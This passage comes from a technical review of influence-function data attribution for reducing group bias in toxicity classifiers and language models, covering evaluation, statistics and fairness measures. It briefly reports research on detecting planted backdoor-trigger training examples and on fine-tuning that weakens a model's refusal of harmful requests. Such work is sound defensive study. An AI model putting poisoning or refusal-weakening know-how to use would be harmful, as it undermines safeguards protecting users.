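| 1 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| 15 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 64.0% | 0% |

The scores accurately predict the effect of deleting one comment but greatly underestimate the effect of deleting twenty. Each deletion changes little while many similar comments remain, but once ten are gone, deleting one more would lower the probability by about 2.4 points instead of the original 0.8.

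The scores can also overestimate how much retraining will reduce the gap. If the remaining comments contain another clue to the religion, such as the name of its place of worship, a retrained network can learn to use that clue instead. The occupation classifiers similarly learned to use other clues when researchers deleted names and pronouns from the biographies.

Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of a small image classifier's training data. The difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished weights also grew. For GloVe, however, Brunet and colleagues' predictions stayed accurate for sets of up to 10,000 documents. Removing data in small batches, which guards against a gap that changes sign, also limits this error, but each batch requires another training run.

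### The usual check

Researchers usually test scores with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK. They draw random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training data, train a model on each and record the quantity of interest f. For each subset, they also add up the scores of the examples it contains. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

$$\text{LDS} = \operatorname{rank\ corr}_{j=1,\dots,m}\left( f(\hat{\theta}(S_j)),\ \sum_{i \in S_j} I_f(z_i) \right)$$

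Here is an invented example in which f is a group gap.

| Subset | Predicted gap (points) | Gap after retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 13.0 |

The order is right except for two swapped pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean the predicted order was perfect, and useless attribution scores would average about zero. The measure ignores the size of the changes, so scores that predict ten times the true effect can still do well. Random subsets also resemble the full dataset far more than a dataset without its highest-scoring examples does. A high LDS is therefore encouraging but doesn't guarantee that deleting those examples will work.

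### Traceprop's results

In September 2026, Nautiyal reported LDS results for Traceprop, the tool that records gradients during training, and for LogIX, an existing attribution tool. The table gives the best result in each setting.

| Model | LDS with attribution | LDS with random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 with its original weights left unchanged | 0.47 | 0.00 |
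| Pythia-160M, fine-tuned for sentiment | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Pythia-160M reached 72% accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of short texts. The noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation possible given random variation between training runs, was only 0.167, with an uncertainty of 0.321. No method's correlation was distinguishable from noise. Nautiyal's explanation is that a pre-trained model relies mostly on what it learned in pre-training, so no single fine-tuning example has much effect.

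This result is weak evidence that the scores are useless, because the ceiling came from only ten subsets. With so few, a rank correlation varies by about a third through chance alone, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. But the result does limit how far the successes in earlier sections extend, because Fair-IJ's linear head and the classifiers of Chhabra and colleagues both used a language model whose weights stayed fixed, and attribution worked in that setting here too.

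Nautiyal also tested whether attribution could find mislabelled examples. Ranking examples by their influence on their own loss gave an AUC of 0.795. Ranking by gradient length gave exactly the same result, because a gradient's dot product with itself is its squared length. Correcting for curvature, as TRAK does, lowered the AUC to 0.781, and ranking by training loss gave 0.705. Attribution therefore found some of the errors, but did no better than gradient length alone. For finding planted examples that taught the model to respond to a hidden trigger, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts worked better than any gradient-based score. Nautiyal withheld the exact figures for that test because the run failed one of its checks.

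Traceprop can also export its scores as audit records. Whoever trains a model can manipulate its influence scores, so an outside auditor should not accept them as proof of what caused a bias.

### Finding harmful examples in larger models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested attribution on two models with seven billion weights each. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless examples. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful answer was one of the 20 compliance examples. LiSSA and DataInf are approximations of the influence function.

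| Method | Llama-2-7B, half harmful | Llama-2-7B, 8% harmful | Mistral-7B, half harmful | Mistral-7B, 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 8% | 50% | 8% |
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 96.0% |

When harmful examples were rare in Llama's training data, the influence scores did no better than chance. Representation similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but finding one is not enough to remove them all. With Mistral, the 20 examples it ranked highest included only 16% of the harmful ones on average. Simple similarity also did worse than attribution in Pan and colleagues' planted gender-bias experiment, where text embeddings found fewer of the biased biographies.

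Li and colleagues offer damping as one explanation. If the damping constant λ is much larger than the curvature, H + λI is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and the score becomes a gradient dot product. In the earlier worked example, λ = 100 changes the curvatures from 4 and 1 to 104 and 101, and example B gets the same misleading negative sign as under gradient similarity. This would explain why LiSSA and the dot product gave almost identical results.

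They also argue that changes in the weights don't reflect changes in behaviour. Harmless fine-tuning moved Llama's weights by a distance of 0.13 and left its compliance with harmful requests almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights the same distance and raised compliance by 91 points. This argument is weaker, because an influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length. Two movements of the same length can have very different effects on f, and the score uses the gradient ∇f to distinguish them.

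### Changing weights compared with rewriting answers

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues asked separately whether the scores find useful examples and whether changing the weight of those examples has the predicted effect. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B on 64,000 instructions with answers. The main target was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

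For each model, they used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should make abstention more likely, and the 1,600 with the lowest scores, which should make it less likely. Each set was 2.5% of the data. They then trained the model again after one of four changes:

- deleting the selected examples
- doubling their weight in the loss
- keeping the instructions but replacing the answers with refusals such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer"
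- keeping the instructions but replacing the answers with statements of compliance

They applied the same changes to random sets of equal size and kept the order of the training data fixed, so differences in order could not affect the results.

Deleting or doubling examples had inconsistent effects, some of them the opposite of what the scores predicted. Neither changing the weights by larger or smaller factors nor selecting 800 or 3,200 examples produced a steady trend.

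Replacing the answers in the same examples with refusals worked. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after this training.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Lowest scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
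| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the answers with compliant ones lowered abstention. Rewriting more examples strengthened both effects. Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples also caused some unnecessary abstention, as the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions fell from 77% to 68%.

The random controls show that the choice of examples mattered. On OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by influence had larger and more lasting effects than selecting them by TRAK, gradient similarity or training loss. These results support the second premise, that the scores can be used to find relevant examples, but not the third, because an influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, and that prediction failed. Rewriting an example changes its gradient, which the original score does not describe.

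The scores may also be better at identifying which examples affect the fairness gap than at predicting whether those examples widen or narrow it. Rewriting examples worked at both ends of the ranking, and selecting them by the absolute value of the score worked about as well as using its sign. Fairness methods that delete examples need the correct sign, because deleting an example that narrows the gap would widen it.

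The pattern was similar for refusing dangerous requests, which Luo and colleagues tested only on OLMo2-7B. The table gives results on HarmBench, where a higher score means safer answers. The unmodified model scored 0.841. The training examples with the highest attribution scores should strengthen refusal.

| Change | Highest scores | Lowest scores | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
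| Doubled weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples lowered the model's safety score, and doubling the weight of the lowest-scoring ones raised it, which is the opposite of what the attribution scores predicted. Rewriting examples had larger effects, mainly when it weakened refusal. On WildJailbreak, another test, rewriting random answers as compliance reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the highest-scoring ones, so the choice of examples did not always matter much.

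No one has yet tested how influence-guided rewriting affects a gap between groups. Luo and colleagues measured bias only as a side effect of the refusal experiment. On BBQ, a question-answering test of social stereotypes, the unmodified model scored 0.368, and scores across all the changes ranged from 0.328 to 0.371. Rewriting random examples produced the largest difference from the unmodified model. On ToxiGen, which tests for hateful text, rewriting the highest-scoring answers as compliance lowered the score from 0.958 to 0.787, so training a model to refuse less can also make it more abusive.

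Rewriting training examples is also harder when the goal is fairness. An answer to an unanswerable question can simply be replaced with a refusal, but a correctly labelled abusive comment has no better label. For a chat model, a developer could rewrite answers to treat men and women alike. For classifiers, the closest existing evidence comes from Yao and Liu, who narrowed a fairness gap by correcting labels they had flipped themselves.

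Luo and colleagues cite Rosser and Lee's removal experiments as a reason to look beyond reweighting, but Rosser and Lee also found a case where editing failed. They stripped all bold formatting from their fine-tuning data, and the retrained model still used bold in as many of its answers as before. In another test, they removed more and more documents that a language model had rated as likely to teach "both sides" answers, but this never reduced the behaviour faster than removing documents at random.

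Refusal was different. When Rosser and Lee trained a model only on coding problems, it did not learn to refuse harmful requests. Adding the quarter of the full dataset that their methods rated most relevant to refusal restored the behaviour. Together, the removal and addition tests are good evidence that particular examples taught the model to refuse. Running both tests for a group gap would be more convincing than removal alone.

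### Bias from pre-training

Deleting or down-weighting fine-tuning examples can't remove a bias that the model learned before fine-tuning. At best, the developer can add or rewrite examples to counteract it.

Rosser and Lee found signs of such earlier learning in OLMo 3. They cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the earlier version of the model continue them. The earlier version also showed most of the behaviours. Its training had already included instructions and answers similar to the fine-tuning data. Removing selected documents worked somewhat better when they started from an even earlier version, which fits this explanation.

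The multi-stage influence function extends attribution to the pre-training data. Bao and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a search for weights that fit the new task without moving far from the pre-trained weights θ_pt:

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2\right]$$

Giving a pre-training document z slightly more weight would move θ_pt by an amount that the ordinary influence function estimates. Fine-tuning then passes on part of that movement. In the notation used here, the effect on f is

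$$I_f(z) = -\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{pt}}(z;\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

where H_pt and H_ft are the curvatures of the two training losses. Bao and colleagues omit the factor −α, which is the same for every document.

The formula also suggests why a bias can survive fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, a fraction α/(h + α) of any change in the pre-trained weights remains after fine-tuning. With α = 1, 10% of the change remains if h is 9, and all of it remains if h is 0. If a fine-tuning set has few comments about a group, the loss may be almost flat in the directions that affect only that group. What the model learned about the group in pre-training would then survive almost unchanged, and deleting some of those comments would make the loss even flatter.

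The method assumes that the weights stay close to their pre-trained values. In two pairs of models, Bao and colleagues found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original length. But the experiment with Llama shows that even a small movement can change a model's behaviour completely.

They tested the method on facts, not bias, by having it find sentences that supported the answers of BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights. With little damping, it outperformed the ordinary influence function and a search for matching words, but even its best results were far from perfect. With more damping, its advantage over gradient dot products almost disappeared.

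Scoring every pre-training document would take about as much computation as one pass of pre-training, so Bao and colleagues first select documents similar in meaning to the question. This shortcut could miss the sources of a group bias, which need not resemble the biased answer. For instance, the articles that increased gender bias in word embeddings included ordinary obituaries of male scientists.

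A high score also doesn't mean that a document supports the answer. When a fine-tuned model generated the false claim that fortune cookies came from China, the highest-scoring Wikipedia article described a similar cookie made in 19th-century Japan and noted that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition.

A developer can test a toxicity classifier for an inherited gap without tracing pre-training documents. The developer fine-tunes the classifier only on comments that mention none of the groups, the equivalent of Rosser and Lee's coding-only test, and then measures the gap. If most of the gap remains, deleting comments about those groups is unlikely to close it.

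## Measuring whether the disparity has fallen

After curating the training data and retraining the model, a developer still has to check whether the gap between groups is smaller. Every measured gap is an estimate from a limited number of comments, and it also depends on the random seed of the training run and on who labelled the comments.

### How precisely a test set measures the gap

In the invented test set, the classifier wrongly flags 40 of 200 harmless comments about a religion and 64 of 800 others. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

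$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a} + \frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{800}} \approx 0.030$$

About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the gap is 0.12, give or take 0.06. In the earlier worked example, deleting 20 comments should lower a gap of 0.12 to 0.106. A fresh sample of the same size would be too small to detect this fall, because chance can easily make gaps measured on two separate samples differ by 0.08. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each sample would need to be about 70 times as large, with about 14,000 harmless comments about the religion. The *WILDS* test set has only 5,355 harmless comments that mention Muslims.

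The smaller group accounts for 90% of the variance in this example. Doubling the comments about the religion would lower the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.2, while doubling the other comments would barely change it. The confidence intervals in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) also widen as the smaller group's share of the data falls.

For measures without a simple formula, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw thousands of new test sets from the original one, allowing repeats, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that these intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. For example, if a classifier flags none of a group's 20 harmless comments, every redrawn sample also has a rate of zero, so the interval for that group has no width.

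Taking the absolute value of the difference between groups biases the measured gap upward. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments in both groups, the true gap is zero, but the gap measured on test sets of 200 and 800 comments would average about 1.9 points. The bias is larger for smaller groups, so a group can seem to be treated worse only because it is small. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends reporting each group's rate with its own interval instead of a difference or ratio.

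### Comparing two models on the same comments

A paired comparison runs both models on the same test comments and counts the predictions that differ. Suppose the new model flags 37 of the 200 comments about the religion and 63 of the 800 others, and the old model also flagged all of these. The gap has fallen from 12 points to 10.6, and only four predictions have changed. The standard error of this fall is 0.9 points, compared with about 4.2 for separate samples. That is still too large to establish a fall of 1.4 points, but with a paired comparison, about three times as many comments would be enough.

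The advantage shrinks if retraining also changes many unrelated predictions. A model that cleared 13 of the comments about the religion and newly flagged 10 others would also flag 37 in total, but the standard error would be 2.4 points. A small edit to the finished weights, such as Fair-IJ's, may therefore be easier to evaluate than full retraining.

### Repeating the training run

A paired test shows whether two particular models differ, but not whether the same deletions would help again with a different random seed. Baldini and colleagues found that changing only the seed moved the equalised odds gap on CivilComments by up to 0.05. The effect was larger on HateXplain, a smaller collection of social media posts. One model's gap there ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across seeds, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%.

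Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, compared this variation with sampling error. They fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times, changing only the seed, and measured its word error rate for each ethnic group. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

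When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates became nine times narrower, but the variation between random seeds hardly changed. Ordinary validation would not have revealed this variation, because error rates on speech like the training data differed by only 0.04 points.

If the standard deviation across seeds is σ, a difference between two single runs is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds 2.77σ. When σ is 2 points, the difference must exceed 5.5 points. The number of runs needed to compare systems reliably depends heavily on the measure. Ginjala and colleagues estimate five runs per system for one comparison between ethnic groups and 94 for a similar one between accents, though six runs are too few to estimate these numbers precisely. Training on more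 varied data reduced the effect of the seed on most measures.

Averaging the disparity over several fine-tuning seeds makes the measurement more reliable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models fine-tuned with three seeds. The scores varied moderately from seed to seed, but their averages correlated strongly with the biases of a fully fine-tuned model. Averaging doesn't reduce the sampling error in the disparity, however, because every run uses the same test comments.

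Researchers can account for both sources of error by also varying the split between training and test data. *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) tested three fairness methods in nine experiments on tabular data, each with 100 splits. No method improved fairness consistently. In nearly every experiment the results varied widely and fairness fell on many splits, so a researcher who tried only one split could have reported either success or failure.

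### Choosing settings on the validation set

Fair-IJ uses the same validation set to calculate the fairness influences, choose how many examples to drop and choose the scaling factor. Each use fits the edit more closely to the comments in that set, so the gap measured on it falls partly because the method has fitted noise.

Suppose that 280 edited models, as many as the Fair-IJ search compares, all had a true gap of 12 points, and that the validation set measured each with an independent error of 3 points. The smallest measured gap would be about 3.4 points on average, so the developer would seem to have removed more than two thirds of the gap. The errors are actually far from independent, because the 280 models are edits of the same original and make many of the same mistakes. This makes the false improvement smaller but doesn't eliminate it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and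 Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives tuning such settings as a prominent example of overfitting to held-out data.

Sattigeri and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by reporting results on a separate test set. Their validation set was also large. It had about 1,800 harmless comments mentioning Muslims, if the share of such comments was the same as in the *WILDS* test set. A developer with 200 such comments would face much more noise.

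Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied models that learn to keep the gap small on their training data. On COMPAS, the gap was larger on new data, especially when the training set was small. Some fairness penalties doubled this difference compared with ordinary training. The theoretical limit that Laakom and colleagues derive for the demographic parity gap grows with

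$$\frac{1}{n_a+2} + \frac{1}{n_b+2}$$

For a fixed amount of data, this limit is smallest when the groups are equally large. For equalised odds, it depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label, which in toxicity data is often the toxic comments about a small group. The same risk applies to influence methods, which fit the gap on a validation set that is usually smaller than the training set.

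Evidence is mixed on how much validation data influence-based methods need. *Fairness Without Harm* (2024) uses influence to choose new training examples, and its results on Adult and COMPAS held up with a twentieth of the usual validation data. FairIF lost nearly all of its improvement in the true-positive gap on CelebA when it used a tenth of its validation data. On FairFace, Wang and colleagues found that FairIF still cut this gap from 6.1 points to 3.0 with a tenth of the data, compared with a cut to 1.1 with the full set.

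A sound split has four parts:

| Part | Use | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fitting the original and the curated models | Only for some methods |
| Scoring set | Calculating the gradient of the gap | Yes |
| Selection set | Choosing the number of removals, the scaling and the decision threshold | Yes |
| Test set | One final comparison of all models | Yes |

The final comparison should include the original model and the random-removal baseline, trained with the same seeds. Each of the three sets of annotated comments should contain enough examples of every combination of group and label, and near-duplicates should stay in the same set. If there are too few annotated comments for three sets, the developer can repeat the whole procedure on many splits, as Agrawal and colleagues did, as long as each repetition keeps its test comments out of scoring and selection.

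### Small gaps from poor classifiers

A classifier that flags nothing has no gap, because all its rates are zero in both groups, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A classifier can also move part of the way towards this. Suppose a developer keeps each of the classifier's flags with probability q and discards the rest at random. Every rate shrinks by the same factor, so on average

$$\text{EO gap}_{\text{new}} = q \times \text{EO gap}, \qquad \text{BA}_{\text{new}} - 50\% = q \times (\text{BA} - 50\%)$$

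where BA is the balanced accuracy. With q at one half, the invented classifier's equalised odds gap falls from 17 points to 8.5, and its balanced accuracy falls from 88.1% to 69.1%. This gives a simple standard for judging any fairness method: it should produce a smaller gap than random discarding does at the same balanced accuracy.

Fair-IJ on T5 passes this test, but discarding flags at random would have achieved most of the same reduction in the equalised odds gap. With four prompt tokens, Fair-IJ cut the gap from 0.150 to 0.019, while balanced accuracy fell from 59.9% to 52.8%. Random discarding to the same balanced accuracy would have cut the gap to 0.042.

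### Moving errors from one group to another

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while errors move between groups. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues simulated this with Kamiran and Calders's group weights, which aren't based on influence scores.

Each of the 3,000 repetitions simulated 10,000 people, some of whom had a medical condition, and trained models with and without weights on the same data. When the condition was rarer in the minority (7%) than in the majority (10%), the weights worked as intended for the minority. The share of minority cases that a logistic regression missed fell by 11.2 percentage points, while the share for the majority rose by 2.0.

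The result was different when the condition was more common in the minority, at 13.5%. The share of missed cases in the minority rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, while the majority's share fell by only about 2 points. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The same pattern appeared with five other types of classifier, although the size of the effect varied.

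The weights make group and outcome independent in the training data. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, this shifts the predicted log-odds for group g by approximately

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid A=g)$$

where logit stands for the log-odds. The shift moves each group towards the overall average. It is larger for a small group, because the large group mostly determines that average. In the invented test set, a third of the comments about the religion are toxic, compared with 23.1% of all comments, so the shift for comments about the religion is −0.51. A comment with a 60% probability of being toxic would fall to 47%, and the classifier would stop flagging it. This would clear some harmless comments, but it would also let through more abuse about the religion.

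These simulations use correct labels and a single threshold, and they don't test influence-based weights. Ionescu and colleagues note that the same shift could correct an error if a group's recorded labels were wrong. They advise practitioners to report each group's error rates alongside parity. This advice also applies to influence methods, especially those that target demographic parity, because a narrower gap doesn't show which group's results changed.

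### Group labels and toxicity labels

Errors in group annotations can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose annotators overlook the religion in 20% of the harmless comments that mention it and wrongly mark 10% of the others as mentioning it. If these errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the measured false-positive rates become 16.0% and 8.6%. The gap appears to be 7.4 points instead of 12, although the classifier hasn't changed. If annotators mainly recognise explicit references and the classifier also mostly flags those, the measured gap could instead be too large.

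Missing annotations also limit which groups researchers can study. Baldini and colleagues compared comments that mention any religion with all other comments, partly because most specific groups made up well under 1% of their data. Such broad categories can conceal differences between groups. BERT's equalised odds gap was 0.18 for comments mentioning any religion, but 0.20 for those mentioning Muslims, 0.10 for Christians and 0.06 for Jewish people. Specific groups also overlap. For example, 40% of the test comments that mentioned men also mentioned women.

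Most toxicity datasets record the identity that a comment mentions, which may differ from its author's. A classifier could treat comments about Black people fairly and still flag too many comments by Black people. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* cites earlier research in which Jigsaw's Perspective API was more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English. A smaller gap on CivilComments is not evidence that bias related to the author's identity has decreased.

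The toxicity labels also depend on the raters. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* compares African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither. Each comment received five ratings from each group. Average differences were small, and for toxicity the difference between African American raters and the control group was not statistically significant. But for about 12% of comments, each of the other two groups' average ratings differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Neither group was consistently stricter. With only five ratings per group, some of these disagreements could be due to chance, but 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments with no large disagreement.

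Such disagreements can change a measured gap a lot. If a second group of raters judged 20 of the 40 wrongly flagged comments about the religion to be toxic, the false-positive rate would fall from 20% to 11.1% (20 of 180), and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 3.1 with the same classifier. The choice of raters also affects which classifier seems best. A model trained on the LGBTQ group's ratings had a higher AUC than the control group's model on HateCheck, a test set for hate speech (0.792 against 0.746), but a lower one on CivilComments (0.869 against 0.903).

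Curating data by attribution has the same problem, because fairness influence measures a training example's effect on the gap computed from the validation labels. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites evidence that when labels are biased, enforcing a fairness measure can make a model less fair by that same measure. Having people from the affected groups relabel even a few hundred test comments would show whether a result depends on the original raters.

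### Why fairness measures disagree

Suppose two methods of curating the training data produce classifiers A and B. The original classifier wrongly flagged 40 comments about the religion and caught 90 of the 100 toxic ones. Classifier A stops flagging 20 of the 40 but catches only 75 of the toxic comments. Classifier B stops flagging 10 and catches 88. Both classify all other comments as the original did.

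| Measure | Original | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive gap | 12 points | **2 points** | 7 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 19.9 points | **8.3 points** | 15.9 points |
| Equalised odds gap | 17 points | 12 points | **10 points** |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 75% | **85%** |

Classifier A is better by the first two measures and B by the last two. A researcher who reported only the demographic parity gap would recommend A, even though it misses a quarter of the abuse about the religion.

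Some measures conflict by definition. Predictive parity requires that a flag be correct equally often in both groups. If the classifier caught 85% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones in each group, the equalised odds gap would be zero. But 84.2% of the flagged comments about the religion would be toxic, compared with 72.6% of the other flagged comments, because comments about the religion are more often toxic.

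Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, found such a conflict on Bias in Bios. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on 200 random samples of the data, then repeated the training with names and gendered words neutralised. Neutralising these words made the models predict "surgeon" and "physician" for more women. The bias against female surgeons decreased when measured by true-positive rates but increased when measured by predictive parity, because the additional predictions included more mistakes. The small samples were also unreliable. With 10,000 biographies, the test set contained only about 41 predicted surgeons, and the true-positive gap favoured women instead of men in some samples.

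*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, 2021) surveys 146 papers and traces the disagreements between measures to the choices built into them. The decision threshold is another such choice, because false-positive and true-positive gaps can change when it moves. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) therefore also compares the groups' AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A developer should choose the main measure before seeing results, based on which errors do the most harm, and report the other measures alongside it.

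### From classification to open-ended text

A smaller gap in a toxicity classifier is weak evidence that the underlying language model would write less biased text. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 language models and found that measures of bias inside the models did not necessarily correlate with measures of fairness in applications, even after adjusting for noisy test data and differences in what the measures covered. *Fair Enough* (2023) cites a similar finding and focuses on performance gaps in the application itself.

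The way a developer changes the model also matters, because adjusting only a linear head on top of BERT, as in one Fair-IJ experiment, leaves everything BERT learned in pre-training unchanged. If the model will write text, the developer has to test its writing, for example by changing only the gender in new biographies and comparing the occupations the model assigns.

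## Accuracy costs and simpler alternatives

Developers can sometimes make a classifier fairer without making it less accurate, though they often assume otherwise, and simpler methods than attribution are sometimes enough. The fourth premise in the case for attribution, that the tradeoff is acceptable, therefore depends on more than how much accuracy a developer is willing to give up.

### Why fairness might cost accuracy

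The argument for a necessary cost has three premises:

1. Training finds the most accurate classifier available.
2. That classifier has a group gap.
3. The test set measures accuracy correctly.

The reasoning is that a limit on the gap leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. Let F be all the classifiers that a model could become, and let F_κ be those with a gap of at most κ. Then

$$\max_{f \in F_\kappa} \text{Acc}(f) \;\le\; \max_{f \in F} \text{Acc}(f)$$

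This inequality always holds, but it compares the best possible classifiers, not the ones that training actually produces.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the measure of fairness. In the invented test set of 1,300 comments, a perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 13.3 points. Closing that gap with the fewest errors means missing 40 of the 100 toxic comments about the religion, which lowers accuracy by 3.1 points. The same classifier has no equalised odds gap, so it meets that measure without losing accuracy. A real classifier may still have to lose some accuracy to meet it if comments about one group are harder to judge.

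A fine-tuned classifier is often not the most accurate one possible, because training minimises the loss on a limited and partly mislabelled sample. A classifier that is both fairer and more accurate may therefore exist. For example, a harmless self-description labelled toxic can widen the gap between groups and cause errors on similar comments, so correcting the label can improve both fairness and accuracy. Li and Liu's "no utility cost" results on tabular data depend on this kind of room for improvement.

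Biased labels undermine the third premise. Suppose raters wrongly marked 20 harmless comments about the religion as toxic in the test set. A new classifier that stops flagging them would score 1.5 points lower on accuracy, even though it is actually 1.5 points more accurate.

An unrepresentative test set can mislead in the same way. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a version of CivilComments in which mentions of gender predicted the toxicity label. The comments fell into two groups, those that mention religion and those that don't, and the pattern held for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. A classifier that looked only for mentions of gender would be 87.5% accurate on such data, with a 15-point accuracy gap between the groups. On balanced data, it would be 50% accurate and have no gap.

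The model they trained behaved partly like this. It was 88.6% accurate on validation data with the same pattern and 72.6% accurate on balanced test data, while the accuracy gap between the religion groups went from 9.5 points to 0.6. To a developer who tested only on data with the same pattern, giving up the shortcut would look like a loss of accuracy.

### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots each classifier as a point, with the gap on one axis and accuracy on the other. Developers produce the points by varying one setting, such as the number of comments they remove.

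| Training data | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 88% | 17 points |
| 500 comments removed | 89% | 12 points |
| 2,000 comments removed | 86% | 6 points |
| 5,000 comments removed | 84% | 8 points |

Removing 500 comments improves both measures, so the developer has no reason to keep the original classifier. Removing 5,000 is worse on both than removing 2,000. The developer's real choice is between removing 500 and removing 2,000. Compared with removing 500, removing 2,000 lowers accuracy by 3 points and narrows the gap by 6 points. These two classifiers form the frontier, the set of classifiers that no other classifier beats on both measures. The argument that reducing unfairness must lower accuracy applies to moves along the frontier, and ordinary training may not have reached it.

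Two methods for reducing unfairness are best compared at the same accuracy or across their full fairness-accuracy curves. If each is tested at only one setting, one can look fairer and the other more accurate just because the first was applied more strongly.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group gets better results or because the other group gets worse ones. The second is called levelling down. If eₐ is the error rate of the worse-served group, e_b is the other group's, and a prime marks the rates after the change, then

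$$G - G' = \underbrace{(e_a - e_a')}_{\text{help for group } a} + \underbrace{(e_b' - e_b)}_{\text{harm to group } b}$$

as long as group a still has at least as many errors per comment. Of the two ways to close the invented 12-point gap, clearing 24 comments about the religion works only through the first term. Flagging 96 more comments on other subjects works only through the second, which makes some people worse off and helps nobody.

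Both groups can also gain accuracy. Alloula and colleagues tried two reweighting methods on CivilComments and three image datasets, all built to contain a similar shortcut. The table shows average results on balanced test data. The other group's accuracy is calculated from the two reported figures.

| What the method balanced | Worse-served group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 76.9% | 6.4 points |
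| The two groups with the gap | 69.4% | 76.6% | 7.2 points |
| The shortcut and the label | 77.9% | 81.1% | 3.2 points |
| The shortcut, the label and the two groups | 79.2% | 81.2% | 2.0 points |

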